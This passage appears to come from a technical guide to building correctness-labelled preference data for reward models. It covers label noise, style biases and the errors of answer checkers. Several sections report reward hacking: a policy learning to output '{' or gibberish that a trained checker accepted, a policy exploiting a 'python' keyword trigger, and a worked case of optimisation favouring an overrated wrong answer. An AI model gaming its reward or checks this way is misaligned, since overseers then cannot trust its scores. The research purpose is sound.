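The formula applies to one question at a time, so a policy's average accuracy doesn't determine how much it can gain. A policy that is right 30 percent of the time on every question rises to 76 percent. A policy that is right 60 percent of the time on half the questions and never on the rest has the same average but rises only to 46 percent, because its accuracy on the other half stays at zero.

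Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analysed repeated rounds of GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward. He proved that the chance of success converges to a value that is higher than the initial chance and depends on both that initial chance and the strength of the KL penalty.

### Four conditions and how each can fail

Learned rewards fall short of this ideal. For correctness pairs to raise accuracy as the argument predicts, the labels must track correctness, the reward model must be able to detect what separates right answers from wrong ones, the policy must sometimes answer correctly, and optimisation must not steer the policy towards wrong answers that the reward model scores too highly.

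Random label errors weaken the training signal, and enough of them reverse it. For the pair with p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.2, training on correct labels produces a score difference of 3.58. If 20 percent of the labels are wrong, the difference shrinks to 1.29, and the answer more likely to be correct still scores higher. At the 58.5 percent error rate that raters reached in the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues, the difference becomes −0.32, and the reward model gives the higher score to the answer that is probably wrong.

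Even perfect labels can't teach a reward model correctness if it can't detect what makes an answer correct. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, argue that this happens in mathematics. A model that outputs only a score has no room to work through the steps, so it relies on proxies such as how detailed the solution is. Suppose the more detailed answer is correct in 70 percent of pairs and the reward model can detect nothing but detail. It learns to score the more detailed answer 0.85 higher, which is the correct log-odds given the information it has. Best-of-N accuracy might improve a little at first. But a policy trained on these scores learns to add detail to wrong answers too, so detail stops being a sign of correctness.

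How a model computes its reward also affects what it detects. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary reward models with the reward that DPO defines through the policy's own probabilities in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They trained both kinds on the same general preference data, using six small language models. The DPO-style rewards depended more on exact wording and usually ranked paraphrased or translated answers less accurately. On mathematics and code, which neither kind had trained on, the DPO-style rewards did about as well or better.

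Razin and colleagues also give an example of a policy that is never right. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters on pairs of valid and invalid Hamiltonian cycles, which are closed routes through a network that visit every point exactly once. On new networks, an ordinary reward model ranked 98.0 percent of pairs correctly and a DPO-style one 99.3 percent, but the language model that supplied the DPO-style reward didn't produce a single valid route, even for the networks in its training set. Reinforcement learning starting from that model would have no correct answer to make more probable, however good the reward. This limit is also one reason researchers dispute whether reinforcement learning adds ability or only brings out what the model already has.

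In one form of reward hacking, a reward model is almost perfect on the policy's current answers but still lowers accuracy. Suppose a policy is right 30 percent of the time. The reward model gives right answers 1 and nearly all wrong answers 0, but it gives 5 to one odd kind of wrong answer that makes up 0.1 percent of replies. It would correctly rank more than 99.8 percent of correctness pairs sampled from this policy. With β at 0.5, the KL formula multiplies the odd answer's probability by e^10, or about 22,000, before dividing to make the probabilities sum to 1. The odd answer then makes up 88 percent of replies, and accuracy falls to 9 percent. With β at 2, accuracy rises to 41 percent because the stronger penalty keeps the odd answer rare. Zhao notes that a reward model's scores away from the labelled data are extrapolations, and that optimisation tends to favour answers whose scores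 are too high.

### Whether checking is easier than solving

A reward model often starts from a language model no stronger than the policy. It can help most where checking an answer is easier than finding one. Checking that the shirt cost 50 dollars only requires taking 80 percent of 50. Checking a proposed Hamiltonian cycle only requires tracing the route, but there is no known fast method for finding such a cycle in every network. The experiment by Razin and colleagues shows that a small model can learn this kind of check without learning to solve the problem.

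In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on sentences that stated 150 invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. During training, they asked the models to supply each fact and, separately, to judge true and false versions of it. The models learned to judge the facts before they learned to supply them, and at some points they judged well above chance while supplying almost no correct answers. Further training on unrelated facts also damaged recall much more than judgment. A reward model could therefore help with facts that a policy has half learned, as long as the policy sometimes produces the right answer when sampled.

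But that advantage has limits. When Davidson and colleagues retrained the models on changed facts, they supplied the new answer but accepted both the old and the new one as correct. A reward model built from such a model would have little basis for choosing between a current officeholder and a former one. The researchers also tested GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on winning lottery numbers, which few texts record. Recall and judgment did not both become fully reliable for any year, and neither ability appeared where there was too little data.

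For some questions, checking an answer is as hard as finding it. A policy might correctly answer that there are 1,229 prime numbers below 10,000 without showing its work. A reward model can confirm that answer only by recalling the figure or counting again. If the policy showed its work, the reward model would have steps to check, but it would have to follow all of them.

Checking an answer can even be harder than producing one when a question has many correct answers, as *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) explains. A solver needs only one correct answer and can choose an easy one, while a checker must judge any answer it is given. For example, it is easy to write a computer program that eventually stops, but no method can decide for every program whether it will stop.

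The same paper proves that telling a right answer from a wrong one is even easier than checking a single answer. If exactly one of two programs stops, you can find out which by running both and waiting. If neither stops, the wait never ends. Correctness pairs always pose the easier problem, because one answer is always right and the other wrong. Reinforcement learning has no such guarantee, so the reward model must also score groups in which every answer is wrong.

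A judge that chooses between two answers can also be right by luck. Wang, Wang and colleagues tested judges that write a critique before choosing. On a set of general human preferences, 20 to 30 percent of correct choices came with a flawed critique, even when the judge was a strong 2025 model. They counted a critique as flawed if it shared too little with a human's main points, so some of these critiques may have been sound but made different points. On mathematics problems, the models rarely reached a right answer through invalid reasoning, because there are far more than two possible answers. A judge's accuracy on pairs can therefore overstate how well it would check a single answer.

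## Choosing questions and pairing answers

Before labelling, dataset builders choose which questions to ask and where the answers come from. The questions determine how many pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer the policy can supply. The source of the answers determines which differences, besides correctness, a reward model could use to tell the chosen answer from the rejected one.

### Questions the policy sometimes gets right

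If the policy answers a question correctly with probability p, the chance that n samples include at least one right and one wrong answer is 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 16 samples, getting both is almost certain for the shirt question, where p is 0.4. The chance drops to 15 percent when p is 0.01 or 0.99, and a question that the policy always or never solves yields no pairs.

Questions that a policy rarely or never answers correctly are common. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the policy failed all eight attempts at 823 of 5,584 MATH problems and solved another 935 only one to three times. A policy that solves a question 10 percent of the time will still fail all eight attempts 43 percent of the time, so it is worth drawing more samples before discarding a question.

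Shi and Jin (2025), in *Heimdall*, give another reason to leave these questions out. They trained a verifier, a language model that reasons about a single solution to a competition problem and then judges it right or wrong. For each problem, they drew 16 solutions from another model, checked the final answers with a program, and removed the problem if its solutions were all right or all wrong. They argue that such problems encourage the verifier to recognise how hard a problem is instead of finding the mistake. Training with this filter raised the verifier's accuracy on solutions to AIME 2024 problems from 62.5 to 94.5 percent. Training without it did worse, and the gap widened as training went on.

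Suppose the policy solves half the questions 15 times out of 16 and the other half once out of 16. A verifier that judges only by the question's difficulty, marking every answer to an easy question right and every answer to a hard one wrong, will be correct 94 percent of the time, yet it can't choose between two answers to the same question. Removing only the all-right and all-wrong questions would leave this shortcut in place. Using equal numbers of right and wrong answers to each question removes it, and correctness pairs do this automatically. Adding all-wrong questions to put scores on a common scale brings the shortcut back, so these questions need their own label.

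*Shorter but not Worse* (2025) points out that filtering out the easiest and hardest problems leaves mostly medium-to-hard ones, which need longer solutions. It keeps moderately easy problems in training to counter the drift towards longer answers.

### Where the answers come from

Sampling all the answers from one model removes most, but not all, differences in style. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) sampled 100 answers to each GSM8K problem from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then picked one right and one wrong answer per problem. The wrong answers averaged 184 words and the right ones 171. *Video Understanding Reward Modeling* (2026) limits such gaps by pairing two answers only if the difference in their word counts, divided by the shorter count, is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, a 100-word answer could pair with one of up to 119 words.

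Pairing a strong model with a weak one supplies wrong answers to questions that the strong model nearly always solves, but the reward model may learn to recognise the writer. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how much a style feature reveals when one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one. If the feature appears in a share p₁ of the first model's answers and p₂ of the second's, guessing the label from that feature alone succeeds with probability:

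1/2 + |p₁ − p₂| / 2

If 90 percent of the strong model's answers have headings and 30 percent of the weak model's do, headings alone predict the label 80 percent of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't change this.

The cues in real data were about this strong. The chosen answer was longer in 82 percent of pairs from two Qwen models and in 87 percent from two Gemma models. Two pairings of Olmo models had no length gap, but Curci and colleagues found other cues in them. A classifier that used only formatting separated chosen from rejected GSM8K answers with 83 and 100 percent accuracy (chance is 50 percent) for two model pairs, one of them an Olmo pair.

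Curci and colleagues assigned the labels by model size without checking the answers, but using an answer key wouldn't remove the cue. Suppose the strong model is right on 80 percent of questions and the weak one on 40 percent, independently. The strong model then writes the correct answer in 86 percent of the pairs that have one correct and one incorrect answer. If the use of headings doesn't depend on correctness, headings predict the label 71 percent of the time. Keeping only one in six of the pairs in which the strong model is right makes the two models equally likely to have written the correct answer in the remaining pairs, so headings no longer predict the label.

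*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a series of reasoning models, pairs bad answers from the stronger of two models with good answers from the weaker. A model rewrote each prompt to be slightly off topic, and the stronger model's answers to the rewritten prompts served as the bad answers. Asking strong models for subtly wrong answers didn't work. Off-topic answers probably teach a reward model more about relevance than about arithmetic, so pairs meant to teach correctness would still need real mistakes from the stronger model.

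Corrupting a correct solution gives a wrong answer in almost the same style, but a reward model can learn to detect the edit. If an editor changes only the last number in a solution to the shirt problem, the result may read "40 / 0.8 = 50. The original price was 48 dollars." A reward model can reject this because the two numbers don't match, without knowing anything about percentages. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports that a model asked to insert errors often stated in the text that it was making a mistake, or made errors that looked unnatural.

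It is therefore better to start with the policy's own mistakes. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) samples wrong answers from the model and creates them by changing an operator or a sign only when the model keeps getting an easy problem right. When edits are necessary, passing the correct answers through the same editing model leaves its traces on both answers in the pair.

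### Reward models respond to the style of particular models

Fein and colleagues also tested whether trained reward models give higher scores to the writing of particular language models. They used five reward models to score 4,800 answers written by 24 language models. For each answer, they measured the probability that each of ten other language models assigned to the text and compared it with the median for the remaining nine. A high relative probability means the text resembles that model's writing more than the others'.

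The correlations between this measure and the reward averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but some were much larger. All five reward models gave higher scores to text that resembled the writing of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. For a Llama 2 model, the correlation was −0.21 with one reward model and 0.16 with another. The test didn't control for answer quality, so some of the Qwen effect may reflect better answers. But quality alone can't easily explain why the two Llama 2 correlations had opposite signs.

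A simple correction to a reward model's internal activations reduced its length bias, but Fein and colleagues judge its sensitivity to model style too complex for that method. This is a reason to address style in the data, by taking equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers from each model family.

### Crossing style with correctness

Trying to remove a reward model's preference for long answers can produce a preference for short ones. Fein and colleagues compared wrong answers with short and verbose versions of the same correct answer. An older reward model ranked the correct answer higher 49.5 percent of the time when it was short and 83.7 percent when it was verbose. A newer model, whose developers had selected its training data to avoid a preference for length, did so 81.2 percent of the time when the correct answer was short and 56.2 percent when it was verbose.

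A crossed design avoids favouring either style by giving right and wrong answers the same range of styles. For the shirt question, it needs four versions:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Correct and plain | 40 / 0.8 = 50. The original price was 50 dollars. |
| Correct and polished | Happy to help! To undo a 20 percent discount, we divide the sale price by 0.8. That gives 40 / 0.8 = 50. The shirt originally cost **50 dollars**. |
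| Incorrect and plain | 40 × 1.2 = 48. The original price was 48 dollars. |
| Incorrect and polished | Happy to help! To undo a 20 percent discount, we multiply the sale price by 1.2. That gives 40 × 1.2 = 48. The shirt originally cost **48 dollars**. |

These give four correctness pairs and two ties:

| First answer | Second answer | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and plain | Incorrect and plain | First is better |
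| Correct and polished | Incorrect and polished | First is better |
| Correct and plain | Incorrect and polished | First is better |
| Correct and polished | Incorrect and plain | First is better |
| Correct and plain | Correct and polished | Tie |
| Incorrect and plain | Incorrect and polished | Tie |

Suppose a reward model adds *a* to the score for correctness and *b* for polish. Its score differences on the four correctness pairs are *a*, *a*, *a* − *b* and *a* + *b*. With the earlier values of *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 1.0, the third difference is −0.5 and the fourth is 1.5. The model ranks the third pair incorrectly, with a loss of 0.97, compared with 0.20 on the fourth. Training therefore lowers *b*, and for any fixed *a* the total loss is smallest when *b* is zero.

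The pressure fades once the reward model ranks every pair correctly. If a is 5 and b is 1, the losses on the last two correctness pairs are only 0.018 and 0.002, so a preference for polish can survive. That preference could still matter when every answer in a group is wrong, because training would then favour the polished ones. The ties address it directly. For a score difference Δ, their loss is:

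loss = −½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

It is lowest, at 0.69, when the two answers score the same, and rises to 0.81 when they differ by 1.

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) used this loss in a similar design called Crome. Crome used a language model to make answers better or worse in one respect, such as factual accuracy, and added the new pairs to UltraFeedback. For ties, the best method on RewardBench attached two answers to an unrelated question, so that neither was relevant. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and the Bradley-Terry loss, accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning pairs rose from 79.4 percent with ordinary training to 88.7 percent with Crome. Every version with ties was more robust than the version without them. Crome relied on a language model's judgment of quality instead of an answer key, so its results support the design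 but don't test it on strict correctness pairs.

Rewriting an answer can accidentally change whether it is correct. Srivastava and colleagues warn that a paraphrase may alter the content, and a capable rewriter might change a wrong answer of 48 to the correct 50. *DynaCF* (2026) rejects a rewrite if it shares too few words with the original or, where numbers matter, does not preserve them. Running the answer checker again on all four versions would catch a changed final answer.

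When new answers are too expensive, reweighting existing pairs can help. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) weighted each pair by its measured effect on benchmark losses. This raised accuracy by 14.2 points on test pairs whose style cues favored the incorrect answer. Overall accuracy was preserved, though it declined on one set of safety questions. Reweighting can't supply a missing combination of style and correctness, so if a dataset contains no plain correct answers, someone has to write or sample them.

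### Near misses and obvious errors

A wrong answer of 32 dollars for the shirt is easy to reject, because the original price can't be lower than the sale price. Rejecting 48 requires knowing what the 20 percent refers to. A reward model trained on a dataset full of wrong answers like 32 could rank pairs with high accuracy and still accept 48.

Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, used a reward model that ranked 98.89 percent of 14,181 correctness pairs correctly. They then trained another model to write well-formatted, convincing solutions with wrong answers. In one case, the reward model scored such a solution 3.34, the correct one 3.21, and an ordinary wrong one −3.13. Of the sources of wrong answers compared, only these convincing errors, used as rejected answers in DPO, improved on prior reinforcement learning for all three policies tested.

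Another method, which takes fewer resources, is to sample many wrong answers and keep the one that the current reward model scores highest. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) did this for test pairs on GSM8K, but kept only pairs in which the correct answer outscored the wrong one by at least 2. Applied to training data, that filter would discard the pairs from which the reward model could learn the most.

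Choosing the highest-scoring wrong answers also concentrates labelling errors. If 3 of 100 answers marked wrong are actually right, and the reward model ranks all three in the top ten, keeping only those ten raises the share of mislabelled answers from 3 to 30 percent. High-scoring answers therefore need stricter checking, and mixing them with randomly chosen wrong answers is safer.

A nearly correct answer also shouldn't be used as the chosen answer. *CodeScaler* (2026) found that labelling programs as correct only if they passed every test produced a better reward model than accepting those that passed more than 70 percent.

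### Pairs per question, subjects and new rounds

If 8 of 16 sampled answers to a question are right, they can form 64 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. If only one is right, the 15 possible pairs all contain the same chosen answer, which the reward model could memorise. Using every pair would also give the first question more than four times the weight of the second. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) keeps at most four pairs per instruction and uses each response at most twice. With those limits, adding new questions gives the data more variety than taking extra pairs from the same question can.

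The dataset needs enough questions in each subject where the reward model will be used, and style must not predict correctness within any of those subjects. Curci and colleagues show that opposite biases can cancel in the total. For example, headings might appear more often in correct answers in mathematics but in wrong answers in programming, so that they don't predict correctness overall. A reward model can still tell the subjects apart and learn to favor headings in one and penalize them in the other. The dataset also needs to cover different answer formats. *AceMath* (2024), an earlier project on mathematical reasoning, added short solutions to 2,000 multiple-choice problems because its reward model would otherwise have seen few such examples.

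Pairs also go out of date as the policy changes. Once training has raised accuracy on the shirt question from 40 to 83 percent, the chance that two samples include one right and one wrong answer falls from 48 to 28 percent. Questions that were too hard may start to yield pairs, and the policy may make new kinds of errors, including some that the reward model scores too highly. Each new round should sample from the latest policy, measure success rates again, and label answers that score unusually high.

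Lambert notes that "on-policy" is used more loosely for preference data than elsewhere in reinforcement learning, since the answers need only come from the current family of models, not necessarily the exact version in training. *AceMath* followed this approach, using its own family of models to answer 30,000 of its 356,000 problems. Keeping some older pairs in each round helps prevent old errors from returning.

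### Mixing correctness with helpfulness

Suppose a rater labels the polished wrong answer about the shirt as more helpful than the plain correct one, while a label based on the answer key ranks the correct one higher. If both labels enter the data with equal weight, the loss is lowest when the reward model gives the two answers the same score. To avoid this, developers can collect helpfulness labels only for pairs where both answers are right or both are wrong, and for questions without a checkable answer.

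Ties can also conflict with helpfulness labels, because raters may prefer the more polished of two correct answers. One solution is to train separate scores for correctness and helpfulness. Another is to drop the ties and keep the four correctness pairs, which are compatible with a preference for polish as long as correctness counts for more.

In *Nemotron-Cascade*'s training for instruction following, an answer that breaks an instruction gets a reward of 0, and an answer that follows it gets 1 plus a preference score between 0 and 1. A passing answer therefore always scores higher than a failing one. The developers also left mathematics out of their general preference training because including it had lowered AIME 2025 results by 2 percent.

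### What each record should contain

If the correctness verdict is stored with each answer, and not only with the pair, one correction updates every pair containing that answer. All versions of a question's answers should also stay in the same data split, because testing on a reworded training answer would overstate accuracy.

| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Question | Identifier, full text, subject and reference answer |
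| Success rate | Number of correct answers and number of samples, with the policy version |
| Answer | Identifier, full text and extracted final answer |
| Source | Model, version and sampling settings |
| Origin | Sampled, edited or rewritten, with the original answer and the editing model |
| Verdict | Correct, incorrect or unknown, with the checker and its version |
| Style | Word count, formatting, and plain or polished |
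| Pair | Identifiers of the two answers and which one is chosen, if either |
| Label type | Correctness, tie or helpfulness, with the person or program that assigned it |
| Selection | Random or near miss, with any reward score used to choose it |
| Round | Collection date and policy checkpoint |
| Split | Training, validation or test, assigned by question |

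## Labelling which answer is correct, and how much error is tolerable

The checker that labels each answer correct or incorrect may be a program, a person or a model, and all three make mistakes. A false positive is a wrong answer marked correct, and a false negative is a right answer marked wrong. A reward model can tolerate many such mistakes if they are random, but far fewer can do more damage if they depend on a visible feature of the answer, such as its notation or tone.

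### Ways to check an answer

Gupta and Joshi (2026) compared 58 studies of checker errors in RLVR in *Checking the Checkers*. They conclude that whether a checker errs mostly by accepting wrong answers or by rejecting correct ones depends on what it tests and who built it.

| Checker | Cost | Questions covered | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key and matching rules | Very low once a key exists | Short final answers | Rejects right answers in unexpected notation |
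| Unit tests | Low to run, higher to write well | Programs | Accept wrong programs that the tests don't expose |
| Proof checker | Low to run, high to formalise the problem | Problems with an exact formal statement | Accepts a valid proof of the wrong statement |
| Experts | Highest | Most questions in their field | Slip on ambiguous or laborious questions |
| Model judge | Moderate | Almost any question | Usually accepts too much |
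| Majority vote | The cost of extra samples | Short answers, with no key needed | Repeats the policy's commonest mistake |

On mathematics, Gupta and Joshi report precision of at least 0.99 for rule-based checkers, meaning at least 99 of every 100 accepted answers are correct. Average recall is only 0.86 to 0.93, so the checkers reject 7 to 14 percent of correct answers. On general science questions, recall falls to between 0.35 and 0.58.

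A checking program may treat "3 hours" and "180 minutes" as different answers, as Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) note in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They also found that such programs accept a smaller share of correct answers from stronger models, which solve harder problems whose answers take more complicated forms. Acceptance also varies with the checker's settings. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, four configurations accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of the same mathematically equivalent rewrites of the answer key.

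Unit tests tend to err in the other direction, by accepting wrong programs. A program that divides every sale price by 0.8 will pass any test that uses only 20 percent discounts. When researchers used 80 times as many tests for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, measured pass rates fell by up to 28.9 percent. Having a language model write the extra tests is risky. In one audit, 61.9 percent of the repair tests that models wrote were defective and rejected the reference solution.

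A proof checker such as Lean certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement matches the original question. If someone formalises the shirt problem as "find 40 plus 20 percent of 40", Lean will accept a proof that the answer is 48.

Experts can check whether an answer matches its question, but their work needs checking too. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with human-written database queries, and had to correct 372 of them (62 percent).

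### Error rates and J

The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that a checker accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of right answers that it rejects. Youden's index, J, combines them:

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

A perfect checker has a J of 1, and one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a J of 0. A checker with a negative J accepts wrong answers more often than right ones.

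The training signal scales with J. For example, suppose a checker has a false positive rate of 5 percent and a false negative rate of 10 percent, and gives a reward of 1 to every answer it accepts. A correct answer receives 0.90 on average and an incorrect one 0.05. The policy learns from the difference, 0.85, which is J. GRPO cancels out the 0.05 that both receive.

After GRPO's division by the standard deviation, s, the average gap is J/s. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used this to derive how w, the probability of a wrong answer, changes during training:

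dw/dt = −η × (J/s) × w²(1 − w)²

Here η is the learning rate. Everything after the minus sign except J is positive, so the sign of J alone determines whether wrong answers become rarer or more common. In this idealised model, a policy trained with any positive J eventually reaches the same accuracy as one trained without noise, but more slowly. Rad and colleagues confirmed the change of direction at J = 0 by training a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks.

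Real training has a limited budget, so noise lowers the final result. At a J of 0.3, the Python policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without noise. With a KL penalty, the loss remains however long training runs, because the odds of a right answer at the optimum grow by a factor of e^(J/β) instead of e^(1/β). With β at 0.5, the shirt policy rises from 40 percent accuracy to 83 percent when J is 1, 78 percent when J is 0.85, and only 50 percent when J is 0.2.

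### Rules compared with model judges

One study in the synthesis measured both kinds of checker on MATH-500, a test set of 500 mathematics problems. The rule-based checker had 10.4 percent false negatives and no false positives, for a J of 0.90. The model judge had 33.6 percent false positives and 16.2 percent false negatives, for a J of 0.50. On another test, a mathematics reward model used as a checker leaned towards rejecting instead, accepting only 2.0 percent of wrong answers but rejecting 39.2 percent of right ones. Many of these measurements used judges from 2024 and 2025. Newer judges may be more accurate, but they also have to check answers from stronger policies.

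Combining rule-based and model-based checking can work better than either alone. Huang and colleagues used a small general model to review only the answers that the rules had rejected. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained with this hybrid averaged 57.3 on six mathematics benchmarks, versus 55.0 with rules alone. Training took about 26 percent longer.

They then fine-tuned the small model to be a better checker. Its precision and recall on a fixed test set both rose, but the policy's average reached only 55.6. After about 450 training steps, the policy had learned to submit a single symbol such as "{" or gibberish, which the checker accepted. Another type of trained checker, which outputs a verdict without writing reasoning, did not show this problem in a similar run.

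Labelling a fixed dataset is less exposed to this kind of attack, because the policy can't search for the checker's weaknesses while the dataset builder makes the labels. The builder can also leave out doubtful answers by using an answer as the chosen one only if the rules accept it, and as the rejected one only if both the rules and a judge reject it.

With the MATH-500 error rates and a policy that is right 30 percent of the time, 4.3 percent of the answers rejected by rules alone would be right. Requiring the judge to reject them too cuts that to 1.1 percent, if the rules and the judge make independent errors. But this also leaves out a third of the wrong answers, which the judge mistakenly accepts. Those may be the most convincing errors and therefore the most useful for training, so they are good candidates for experts to check.

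### Majority vote

Majority voting needs no answer key. The policy answers a question many times, and the most common final answer becomes the label. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* describes an experiment in which these labels raised a model's MATH-500 score by 23.2 points, compared with 24.6 for true labels. The same model also gained from random rewards, so this result is weak evidence of the labels' quality.

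Majority votes can seem more accurate for building preference pairs than they are. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which only 37 percent of the majority labels were right at the start of training, but 92 percent of the rewards were. When the most common answer is wrong but only a small share of the samples give it, most of the other answers are wrong too, and they correctly receive no reward.

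Preference pairs don't benefit from this effect, because the chosen answer always comes from the majority. If every question supplied the same number of pairs, 63 percent of the pairs would have a wrong chosen answer. The shirt policy gives 48 in 60 percent of its replies, so the vote would usually select 48, and every pair would then rank its answers in the wrong order.

A little outside checking of the labels helps a lot. In one experiment in the synthesis, the majority answer was accepted as the label only after a Lean proof confirmed it, and training on these labels matched the results of training on true labels.

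### From wrong verdicts to wrong pairs

Suppose a policy produces 1,000 answers, of which 300 are right, and the checker has a false positive rate of 5 percent and a false negative rate of 10 percent. The checker accepts 270 right answers and 35 wrong ones, so 88.5 percent of the accepted answers are right. It rejects 665 wrong answers and 30 right ones, so 95.7 percent of the rejected answers are wrong.

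If we pair accepted answers with rejected ones at random, about 85 percent of pairs (0.885 × 0.957) are in the correct order. About 15 percent are ties, with two right or two wrong answers. Only 0.5 percent are reversed, because both labels must be wrong for that to happen.

The same checker gives very different results on harder and easier questions:

| Answers that are right | Correct order | Both right | Both wrong | Reversed |
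|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 36% | 0.1% | 64% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 85% | 4% | 11% | 0.5% |
| 80% | 69% | 29% | 1% | 0.4% |

On the hardest questions, the checker accepts more wrong answers than right ones. Cutting its false positive rate from 5 to 0.5 percent would raise the share of correctly ordered pairs on these questions from 36 to about 85 percent. On easy questions, most of the errors are right answers that the checker rejects. Dataset builders should therefore check accepted answers most carefully when the policy's success rate is low, and rejected answers when it is high.

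This calculation assumes that the checker's mistakes on two answers to the same question are independent, which isn't true when the answer key is wrong. If the key for the shirt question gives 48, the checker accepts every 48 and rejects every 50, so all the pairs are reversed. The overall error rate can therefore be low even when every label on some questions is wrong.

### Random errors and errors tied to style

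Random flips shrink the gap between two scores, and a short formula shows why the order survives. Let q be the chance that the better answer wins a pair before any flips, and ε the share of labels that someone then flips at random. The new chance, q′, satisfies:

q′ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(q − ½)

As long as ε is below one half, q′ stays on the same side of one half as q, so the better answer keeps the higher score. The factor 1 − 2ε is J for a checker whose two error rates both equal ε. Flipping 40 percent of the labels shrinks the earlier score gap from 3.58 to 0.38 but doesn't reverse it. The smaller gap takes more pairs to distinguish from chance.

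Labelling errors tied to style can make the reward model rank incorrect answers above correct ones. Suppose a judge accepts the four kinds of answer at different rates, and all four are equally common. The reward model then learns the log-odds of acceptance, for the same reason that it learned the log-odds of correctness from perfect labels.

| Answer | Judge accepts | Learned score |
|---|---|---|
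| Correct and polished | 95% | 2.94 |
| Correct and plain | 60% | 0.41 |
| Incorrect and polished | 70% | 0.85 |
| Incorrect and plain | 5% | −2.94 |

On average, this judge accepts 77.5 percent of right answers and 37.5 percent of wrong ones, so J is 0.40. If its errors were random, every right answer would score 1.75 above every wrong one. Instead, the polished wrong answer scores 0.44 above the plain correct one, an error that a single value of J doesn't show and that more labels from the same judge would only reinforce.

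Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled experiment in which the checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python". Accuracy fell from 85.6 to 0.6 percent because the policy could easily produce the trigger. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. Similarly, if most answers with some unusual feature in a dataset are wrong but marked correct, a reward model trained on that dataset can learn to favour the feature, and the policy can then exploit the reward model.

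### How much error training has tolerated

The best-known tolerance results come from RLVR. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and reversed the rewards for a random share of questions. With 40 percent of questions reversed, the model's best score on MATH-500 was 72.02, compared with 75.85 with none reversed and about 5 before training. At 50 percent, training collapsed, as expected when J is 0.

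Llama-3.1-8B, whose reasoning is weaker, fell to 0 at only 30 percent, where J is still 0.40. J alone therefore doesn't determine tolerance. Qwen also reached 70.21 when Lv and colleagues rewarded stock phrases such as "first, I need to" and ignored the answer. Much of Qwen's gain evidently didn't depend on correct labels, which probably explains part of its tolerance.

Zhu and Kang found larger accuracy losses when labels repeated a model's own mistakes. In a dataset of supposedly wrong answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they found that 16.4 percent were right, because the answer key had listed only one of several valid answers or the checker had missed an equivalent form. They removed those and trained the model with the remaining wrong answers as the key. Accuracy was 8.5 to 10 points lower than with clean labels, and no better than when they rewarded only the format.

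The loss grew with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10 percent to 9.8 points at 100 percent. A method that corrects rewards for known error rates didn't solve the problem, even when Zhu and Kang supplied the true rates. Correcting the 600 database examples improved accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 percent across five models. The loss may be small at the error rates of a carefully checked mathematics dataset, but these experiments don't establish a threshold below which errors are harmless.

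These results apply to reward models only by inference. An RLVR policy is trained directly on each verdict, whereas a reward model averages over many labels and then scores unlabelled answers. Averaging should reduce the effect of random errors, but the reward model can also carry a systematic error over to new questions.

Direct tests of labelling error in reward models have used general preference data rather than correctness labels. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024, *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*) flipped 30 percent of the labels in four datasets. Their reward models, small by current standards, kept between 79 and 95 percent of their original accuracy, and the predicted probabilities moved towards one half. These percentages understate the loss because guessing already gives 50 percent accuracy. For example, a reward model that drops from 70 to 63 percent accuracy keeps 90 percent of its accuracy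 but loses about a third of its advantage over guessing.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tested how well additional data compensates for label noise. They treated a 70-billion-parameter reward model's scores as true and trained smaller reward models on up to 300,000 pairs, with 33.6 percent of the labels reversed. The gain from selecting answers still grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs. This growth is slow, since doubling the data from 150,000 to 300,000 pairs raises that square root by only 3 percent.

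In that experiment, labelling mistakes were most likely between answers of nearly equal quality, where they do little harm. A mistake on a correctness pair always ranks a wrong answer above a right one, so the tolerable error rate may be lower.

Lv and colleagues also trained policies with reward models of different accuracy, again on helpfulness. The policy trained with the 85 percent accurate model beat the one trained with the 75 percent accurate model by a net 4 percent of comparisons, and the one trained with the 65 percent accurate model by a net 25 percent. The least accurate reward model also gave scores that were closer together, so accuracy may not explain the whole drop in performance.

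### Right answers from faulty reasoning

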